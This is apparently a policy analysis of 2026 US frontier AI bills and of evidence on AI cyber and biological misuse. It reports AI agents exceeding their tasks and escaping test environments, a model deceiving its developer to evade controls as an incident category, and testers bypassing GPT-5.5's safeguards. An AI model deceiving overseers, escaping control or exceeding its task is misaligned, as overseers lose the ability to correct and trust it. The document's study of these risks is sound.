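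| FRONTIER Act (House bill, 2026) | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, pass yearly audits | None yet |
| SAFE AI Act (House outline, 2026) | Write a safety framework, report incidents, accept outside checks | None yet |
| White House Accord (2026) | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None, because it is voluntary |

The three state laws share core requirements for transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from AEI, a right-leaning think tank. Illinois also requires independent compliance audits (Tam, *United States*), a requirement that California dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53. None of the three laws requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model. OpenAI advocated such licences in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

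The White House Accord is the weakest of the eight. The Associated Press reported that its signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce those promises. The accord may still influence how the six companies that signed it operate, and it took effect without Congress.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would divide developers into two tiers. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a government-licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions were good enough.

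The June draft had required that second check of every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For companies in the lower tier, much would now depend on the minimum requirements that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set for the plans.

The bill's preemption clause, Section 9(b), would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Utah's HB 286, the transparency bill that Doug Fiefia wrote and the White House opposed, shows how the clause would divide the risks between governments. HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a public safety plan, and a child protection plan if their chatbots were likely to reach minors. Under Section 9(b), Utah could probably still require the child protection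 plan but not the public safety plan, which covers catastrophes. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, so a state could require both plans.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still asking experts and committees for advice when they released its outline, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Celeste Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work, and Jacobs justified it by pointing to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. None of the three sponsors' statements mentions biological weapons. This is a small sign of which danger concerned them in November, but the eventual bill could well cover pathogens.

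### What counts as a catastrophe

A frontier AI law needs to define the harm it is meant to prevent. The table compares four texts. In the table, "weapon" means a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

| Text | Smallest harm that counts | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Helping to create or use a weapon that causes mass casualties | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Serious crimes by a model with limited human oversight |
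| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Expert-level help with a weapon | Attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight | A model evading the control of its developer or user |
| FRONTIER Act | Same as SB 53 | Help with a weapon that is not publicly available | The same kind of help with a cyber weapon, or attacks without meaningful human oversight | Same as SB 53 |
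| EU code of practice | No figure | Making attacks or accidents with a weapon much easier | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks | People losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model |

New York's legislature first set the RAISE Act's threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, before changes brought the act closer to California's law.

All four texts address each of the three risks, but their wording leaves different gaps. SB 53 might cover large attacks on power grids, an example given in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The Great American AI Act draft has the same gap. The FRONTIER Act mostly closes it by adding cyber weapons to its list of weapons, so the Act could cover a model that helps someone write destructive malware even if that person supervised all of the model's work.

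The condition that a model's help is "not publicly available" matters most for biology. Much of the science behind dangerous pathogens is in journals and textbooks, and the FRONTIER Act separately excludes information that anyone can get in a substantially similar form elsewhere. A company could therefore argue that its model only repeated published information. This would be harder to argue if the model had worked out why a particular person's experiment kept failing, since textbooks don't contain that kind of specific diagnosis.

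The harm must also come from a single incident. If a model helped thousands of unconnected fraudsters steal a total of $2 billion, no single theft would reach the threshold. The bill also doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as damage. Both limits keep the bill focused on sudden disasters and exclude most present harms, however large their total.

The computing threshold could also become outdated. The Under Secretary could raise it above 10^26 operations by regulation but could not lower it. If better training methods let a company build a model with dangerous biological capabilities using a tenth as much computing, Congress would have to amend the law to cover that model.

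### What developers would have to report

The FRONTIER Act makes misalignment easier to report than misuse. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or steals them
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model
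- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk

A developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, but would have to report misuse only after it had caused catastrophic harm, unless the misuse involved stolen or altered weights. If a gang used a model to extort $100 million from a hospital chain, the developer would apparently not have to report it, even though the attack would show what other gangs could do.

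SB 53 is narrower because it counts loss of control only when someone dies or suffers bodily injury. That would exclude an incident like the Hugging Face breach unless another category applied. The FRONTIER Act might have covered the breach, but it does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have replied that the agent was trying to do what the test asked of it. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to the bill because of the breach (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

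Another House bill, Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act from June 2026, would require reports much earlier. It would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Reports would cover matters such as attempts to resist shutdown, abilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure, and biological threats. Officials could then learn that a model was good at designing pathogens before anybody used it for that purpose. However, companies would have less reason to look for such abilities if they had to report them within seven days of finding them.

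Naming a risk in a definition also does little to determine how much work a company must do on it. The FRONTIER Act tells developers to identify their own risk thresholds, then test their models against them. A company could spend months testing for cyber risks, test only lightly for deception, and still have a section on each in its framework. The licensed reviewers are supposed to catch this unevenness at the largest companies. The Under Secretary could also form expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on which reviewers to license.

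### Who could stop a dangerous model

Most of these texts require developers to prepare and report. The SAFE AI Act outline goes further by including an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general go to court over a dangerous model, but SB 53 relies on disclosure and fines.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a bill Anthropic has drafted with a narrower emergency power. The government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. That would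 prevent a repeat of the export licence that shut down Anthropic's own models in June, so the company has an obvious interest in the clause. Requiring a judge's approval would also give other developers some protection against an arbitrary order.

The draft names all three frontier risks, but Dario Amodei's later proposals concentrate on loss of control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he published an outline for legislation on 30 November. The outline included risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. It would also let the government block models it judged unsafe. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough, and promoted a bill with Sanders to ban AI that people cannot control.

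A waiting period is meant for AI systems that speed up their own development until people can't check them fast enough. It would do little about a model that helps someone grow a virus the day after its release. None of the definitions in the enacted American laws lists this self-acceleration as a separate danger, though it could lead to a loss of control, which they do cover.

### What 684 federal documents cover

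The bills above were written to deal with frontier AI, so they name frontier risks. Seeing how often those risks appear in federal policy generally also requires looking at documents about hiring software, weather forecasting and government purchasing. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines this wider range in 684 federal AI documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The documents come from AGORA, an AI policy archive run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that includes proposed and enacted laws, executive orders and agency documents.

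A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on the 24 risk categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. A score of 1 meant the document did not mention the risk. A score of 2 meant it mentioned the risk briefly, usually in no more than a few sentences, with no specific measures against it. A score of 3, which the researchers call "good coverage", required clear measures and procedures, typically at least a paragraph. One document could cover several risks.

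The researchers then calculated two figures for each risk. *Breadth* is the share of all 684 documents that mention the risk, and *depth* is the share of those documents that give it good coverage. Multiplying the two gives the share of all documents with good coverage of the risk.

| Risk category | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Depth | Good coverage as a share of all 684 |
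|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security | 332 | 73 | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 | 38.8% | 9.1% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 42.9% | 7.0% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26.1% | 7.0% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 32.5% | 5.8% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 42.5% | 5.4% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26.3% | 1.5% |
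| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 | 4.8% | 0.1% |

AI pursuing its own goals is the category closest to misalignment. Only 10 documents covered it well, compared with 48 for cyberattacks and weapons. Most of that gap exists because nearly three times as many documents mentioned cyberattacks and weapons. Those documents were also about 1.6 times as likely to go into detail on the subject as the documents that mentioned AI pursuing its own goals.

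Federal proposals rarely addressed misalignment before the fights of 2026. One that did was a 2025 Senate bill, available on Congress.wiki, which called for a plan that would summarise the results of government tests for self-replication and "scheming behaviors", meaning attempts by a model to deceive the people in charge of it.

Weapons and cyberattacks received good coverage in more documents than discrimination did, though in fewer than fraud, so the figures do not show that present harms dominated federal policy. The high count for system security refers to attacks on AI systems themselves, not attacks that people carry out with AI. More than half of the documents mention public administration or national security, and an agency that buys an AI system has good reason to want it secure.

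### How far to trust the counts

Hung and colleagues gave every document equal weight, whether or not it became law. An executive order that directs the entire government counts as much as a section of a flood-forecasting act that sets up a research fellowship and lists AI as a possible research priority. The figures therefore measure what officials and legislators wrote about more than what anyone must do.

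The collection also includes nothing from after Anthropic announced Mythos, so it predates most of the events that renewed Washington's attention to frontier risks. The June testing order, the FRONTIER Act and Moran's bill are missing. Several of these name loss of control, so an updated count would probably show more coverage of misalignment. But in a collection of the same size, 38 more documents would have needed to cover misalignment well for it to reach the 7% that weapons and cyberattacks had.

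General laws are missing too, because AGORA only covers documents about AI. Breaking into computers and developing biological weapons were federal crimes long before language models existed, and those laws apply whatever tools a person uses. The counts therefore understate how much the law already covers misuse. They probably understate coverage of misalignment less, since older laws were written for harmful acts by people or companies. A developer might still be liable for negligence if its model escaped and did damage.

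These data combine cyber and biological misuse in one category, which also includes chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons. All 48 documents with good coverage of this category could in principle be about something other than pathogens. The share for biological misuse is therefore at most 7% and could be much lower.

Misalignment may also be covered under "dangerous capabilities". That category includes deception and self-proliferation, and its definition mentions misaligned systems as one way these abilities could cause mass harm. If all 40 documents with good coverage of dangerous capabilities were about misalignment, and none overlapped with the 10 already counted, the total would rise to 50, or 7.3% of the collection. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on where the categories divide.

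The scoring is another source of error. The researchers chose Claude to score the documents after comparing several models and human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, warns that Claude tends to find coverage where a document only uses governance language, and that its scores show broad patterns better than precise quantities. A systematic check was still under way, according to the initiative's description of the map. The misalignment group has only 10 documents, so three mistakes would change its share from 1.5% to about 1% or 2%, but would not close a gap of almost five to one.

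The paper's appendix also swaps the definitions of the weapons and fraud categories, probably through a copying mistake. If the counts were swapped too, 62 documents would have good coverage of weapons and cyberattacks instead of 48, and misalignment would look even more neglected by comparison.

### What experts would have prioritised

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for judging neglect that uses the same 24 categories. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries with the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

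Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies added no new protections against AI risks, and again assuming that both made practical, cost-effective efforts.

With no new protections, the experts on average gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance. Saeri and colleagues report that practical efforts lowered the estimate for misalignment by 8 points to 9%, so it must have been about 17% without them. By this benchmark, federal documents badly neglected misalignment. They gave weapons and cyberattacks almost five times as much good coverage as misalignment, although the experts considered a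 catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks only about a quarter more likely.

The gap looks smaller in another survey question, which asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8%, and misalignment was not among the top five. So even experts who thought misalignment could be catastrophic may not have wanted legislators to start with it.

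The gap between expert concern and federal coverage is even larger for power centralisation, where AI concentrates wealth and control in a few hands, than for misalignment. Experts gave it an 18.0% chance of causing a catastrophe and ranked it second among their top concerns, yet only one federal document covered it well. Frontier laws would hardly help, because their definitions count deaths, injuries and damaged property, while the survey also counted losses such as the collapse of democratic institutions. A small group could use AI to take lasting control of a country without reaching the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

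The survey sets a much higher threshold for "catastrophic" than the laws do. It requires more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is 20,000 times the deaths and 100 times the losses in the FRONTIER Act. An incident that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under the bill but only "substantial", the middle level, in the survey. The experts' percentages therefore don't measure how likely a model is to cross the legal threshold. For the same risk, that likelihood should be considerably higher than the survey's figure.

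The percentages are also very uncertain and may be too high. The experts study AI risks, some volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. They say their results broadly match those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, so a figure of 20% could still be nearly ten times too high. Such an error matters less for comparing risks if the experts exaggerate them all about equally. But different groups of between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and they disagreed more about misalignment than about risks with a history, such as cybercrime. The experts also answered before Mythos and the Hugging Face breach.

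The experts' answers do support the frontier laws' basic choice to put duties on developers. For most risks, they thought the companies that build general-purpose models and the governments that oversee them were most responsible for dealing with the problem, while users and the public were most exposed. But they weren't asked which measures would work, so their answers don't show that a published framework or a yearly audit is the right duty.

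Neither the survey nor the document counts explain why misalignment received so little detailed coverage. Hung and colleagues suggest that federal documents cover risks best when they resemble those regulators already handle, such as privacy, and cover technically difficult ones in little detail. This could happen without any political conflict. Lobbying could have had the same result, and so could the fact that few legislators had heard of misaligned AI in 2020. The published totals combine six years of documents, so they cannot show whether coverage grew after the campaign for SB 1047 or stalled during the arguments over preemption. A fairly easy first step toward finding out would be to count the same documents by year and separate enacted laws from proposals.

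## What happened to cyber misuse

Researchers have measured AI's hacking ability more thoroughly than the other frontier risks, which makes it easier to judge whether cyber misuse got the attention it needed. In the spring of 2024, while California was considering SB 1047, the best models could barely complete beginner hacking tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-secured simulated company network with no deliberate way in.

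### How quickly hacking ability grew

AISI measures the speed of progress with *time horizons*. Its staff rate each hacking task by the time a human expert would need, then estimate the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to almost sixfold.

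AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The earlier acceleration looks fairly solid, since the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5 months when any one model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from separate software engineering tests by METR, a research non-profit.

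Time horizons are weaker evidence about real attacks. Each task tests a narrow skill, such as finding a weakness in one program, while an intruder has to chain dozens of steps. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the tests could barely measure how much better the next model was.

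To test models on longer attacks, AISI builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours.

| Reported | Simulated network | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Later version of Mythos Preview, 6 of 10; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 |
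| May 2026 | Cooling Tower, which includes industrial systems | Later version of Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol, none |

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were easy targets. The models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In April AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. That is still a concern for organizations such as town councils and dental practices, whose networks may well be small and weakly defended.

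AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). More computing or a human guide could have improved them. But some features of the test made the attack easier than it would be in practice. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had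 switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's standard protections, and that no security team was watching. On the other hand, the network lacked the old, half-forgotten software that most real companies have, which would probably have helped an attacker.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. But he said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

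### OpenAI's move from "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts models into levels of danger. Under it, the company does not release a "High" model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A "Critical" model also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. In August it said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

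It is hard to judge how fast seven months between the two levels is, because nobody has measured how far apart they are and OpenAI decides for itself when a model has crossed one. Part of its evidence was a perfect score on a test that Astra might have seen in training. OpenAI then wrote a new test based on 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

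Outside testing also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in challenges on real software and hardware, Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the tiers are only a rough guide to difficulty.

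### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals did not need a model as capable as Astra to carry out attacks with AI. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a program that directs AI models through an intrusion. Its developer had published it in July for authorised security testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes attacks since at least August on targets that include banks, governments and health care. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after starting on a target. The program also lets people with little technical skill attack several organisations at once. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies remain in circulation.

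Attackers mostly ran ARTEX with inexpensive Chinese models that had no obvious guardrails against this kind of work. AISI's results for Astra are therefore a poor guide to what most victims face today. So many networks are not hardened that attackers have little use for a model that can defeat one that is. The FBI's notice shows that AI-driven cyber misuse is already causing harm, but it gives examples rather than a count, so it cannot show how much AI has increased the total number of attacks.

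### Who acted without a new law

One major American effort began before SB 1047. In August 2023 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. It ran the contest with a federal health research agency. In the final round, seven teams found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. The organisers began publishing the winning tools in August 2025 for anyone to use.

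Developers restricted their own models. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Airbus Protect (2026). OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit its most advanced cyber functions to a few testers, and later extend them to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also trained Astra to resist attempts to get around its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep trying after a refusal, so OpenAI also relies on monitoring to catch requests the model fails to refuse.

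Governments mostly tested models and gave advice. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which already had agreements with American developers, worked with AISI in July to test the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents exceeded their task in one of them, but by 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The British government was also trying frontier models in its own cyber defence, as it describes in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The FBI has started a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend themselves, Otto (2026) reports in *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools*.

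None of this needed a frontier AI law, and most of it happened while Congress was debating preemption. That counts against the idea that the debate left no attention for cyber misuse. Staff at DARPA or the NCSC could work on defences whatever happened to a House bill.

### How much time restricted release buys

Restricted release gives defenders a head start. The developer first offers a new model to organisations that can repair widely used software. They use it to find flaws, then write fixes and send them to everyone who runs the software. If those users install the fixes before attackers get a similar model, the attackers will find fewer ways in. AISI calls this head start "preparation time".

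Mythos Preview's partners soon lost exclusive access to that ability when OpenAI released the similarly capable GPT-5.5 to the public, relying on safeguards to prevent misuse. AISI's testers needed only six hours to develop a way around the safeguards that worked on every malicious request they tried, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked. Holding a model back can protect people only until a competitor releases a similar model with weaker protection.

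Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit the head start further, because users can remove the safeguards and run their copies where no developer can monitor them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two of these models with earlier closed ones. The stronger was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It matched the best closed models from February on narrow hacking tasks, and got as far in the simulated networks as a closed model from November 2025. AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI, the American testing centre, found a similar lag in general ability, rating GLM-5.2 about level with an OpenAI model from December 2025.

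At that distance, open models would have caught up with Mythos Preview between August and November 2026 and would catch up with Astra between January and April 2027. Haigh also expects open models comparable to Astra in 2027. But AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open models can repeat the recent jumps, so defenders may have more time, or less if the gap keeps narrowing.

Open models are also cheap. A long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model, so an attacker using that model can afford many failed runs.

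The head start also depends on people installing the fixes. A published fix can make things worse for those who don't, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. Defenders without special access may also find the best models frustrating to use. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A large bank can apply to a programme for trusted defenders, but a hospital with two IT staff may not have time to apply.

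### What small operators still lacked

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to take offline any internet-facing system they cannot patch or monitor. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh said the urgency was new but acknowledged that none of the advice was. He said the tools to protect the country already existed.

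For many small operators, though, the obstacle is a lack of money and staff. A hospital may depend on a system that its manufacturer no longer updates, and switching it off could mean cancelling appointments. A town that runs its own water supply may have nobody on duty to install a fix at night. ARTEX finds systems like these easily. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* lists old services and supplier portals among the tool's best targets, because owners give them less attention than their main products. Careful organisations can suffer too. One attack on customers of a cloud backup service opened a way into the accounts of more than 2,250 other organisations.

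In the United States, CISA lost a third of its staff as the models improved, and the June executive order gave it more work without new money. Help for hospitals may not have fallen by a third, since some of the people who left may have worked on other subjects. But the agency seems unlikely to be able to offer more help with so many fewer people.

Congress also let the 2015 law on sharing threat information lapse at the end of September 2025, then revived it only temporarily that November. The law matters more as attacks get faster. If an intrusion takes three hours, one victim's warning has to reach the next target almost immediately. A company's lawyers will hesitate to approve sharing that quickly if they don't know how long the law will protect the company.

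The fight over frontier AI caused neither problem. It may have delayed a long-term renewal of the 2015 law, because the draft Great American AI Act included that renewal, but Congress could have renewed the law in a separate bill at any time.

### Where the neglect was

The public was paying attention to cyber misuse by the end of 2026. AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry, and some of the ministry's online services were down for days. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 next year. Some of the worry may have been misplaced. According to *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026), the FBI published its ARTEX warning during a run of failures at Microsoft, American airports and several banks, but officials had not linked any of those failures to ARTEX.

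Legislators also addressed cyber misuse. SB 1047 and the main frontier bills after it covered major cyberattacks, though their thresholds would exclude most of the attacks that the FBI described. In responding to the Hugging Face breach, legislators focused on the developer. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, LaCasse reports. Such an inquiry may make AI companies more careful, but it doesn't fix outdated software at hospitals.

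Cyber misuse was neglected mainly in working attention, and only partly even there. Companies and governments put a lot of skilled work into measuring models and finding flaws. Much less seems to have reached the people who must install the fixes, although nobody has published a full account of the spending. DARPA's contest had the same imbalance, with $29.5 million planned in prizes for building the tools and $1.4 million added to help get them into use.

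## What happened to biological misuse

Nearly every frontier AI bill since SB 1047 has named biological weapons. By the end of 2026, AI-assisted hacking had many victims, but no AI-assisted biological attack appears to be publicly known. Legislators therefore had to judge the danger using experiments and what companies reported about their own models. The screening of synthetic DNA orders, one of the main defences against such an attack, developed almost entirely outside the AI bills.

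### What beginners managed in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial so far of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The trial ran in the summer of 2025 with 153 people recruited around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

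For eight weeks, the participants came in for four hours a day and worked without instruction on five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant belonged to.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). A larger share of AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

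The trial had too few successes to rule out that AI made a difference. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the main measure, the results are compatible with AI users being anywhere from a quarter as likely to succeed as those without AI to 2.6 times as likely. At the top of that range, about one in six beginners using AI would have finished, which would be alarming if many people tried.

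After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success, but a tenfold improvement is very unlikely for those models and tasks. People with AI also got further before they stopped, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Some of them might have finished given more time.

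An attack would be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. They also used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, and might be a trained biologist. Trained biologists could probably do more harm than beginners, but no published trial seems to have compared them with and without AI in a real laboratory.

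### Why the trial does not settle the question for 2026

The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which their developers had replaced several times by late 2026. In November the research organisations SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the advice those models gave participants during the trial. It reports that the advice was often wrong and that 2026 models were more accurate.

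This matters because one common explanation for the beginners' failures was that they lacked *tacit knowledge*, the skill people acquire only through practice. A better model cannot supply that skill, but it can stop recommending the wrong materials. If bad advice caused many of the failures, beginners could probably do more now than the trial showed. How much more is unknown, because they may be unable to follow even accurate advice.

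Studies done entirely on computers have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that experts had also tried. But the models often scored higher alone, so beginners did not get the best results the models could give, and the same could easily happen in a laboratory.

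OpenAI has also begun testing AI agents on the messy results of routine experiments, such as ambiguous images and conflicting observations. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 such tasks in November 2026 and reported improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The company wants to help scientists, but an agent that can tell why an experiment failed would be useful to an attacker too.

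By the end of November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial using that year's models. The 2025 trial took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended. At the current pace of AI development, companies will have replaced the models tested in even a prompt trial by the time its results are published.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Companies cannot wait for such trials before they release a model. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and the higher one concerns help with new weapons that could do far more damage. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its most capable models had reached only the lower threshold.

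In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed it below the higher threshold. Earlier that year, Anthropic had asked biologists with doctorates to plan dangerous projects on paper. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable.

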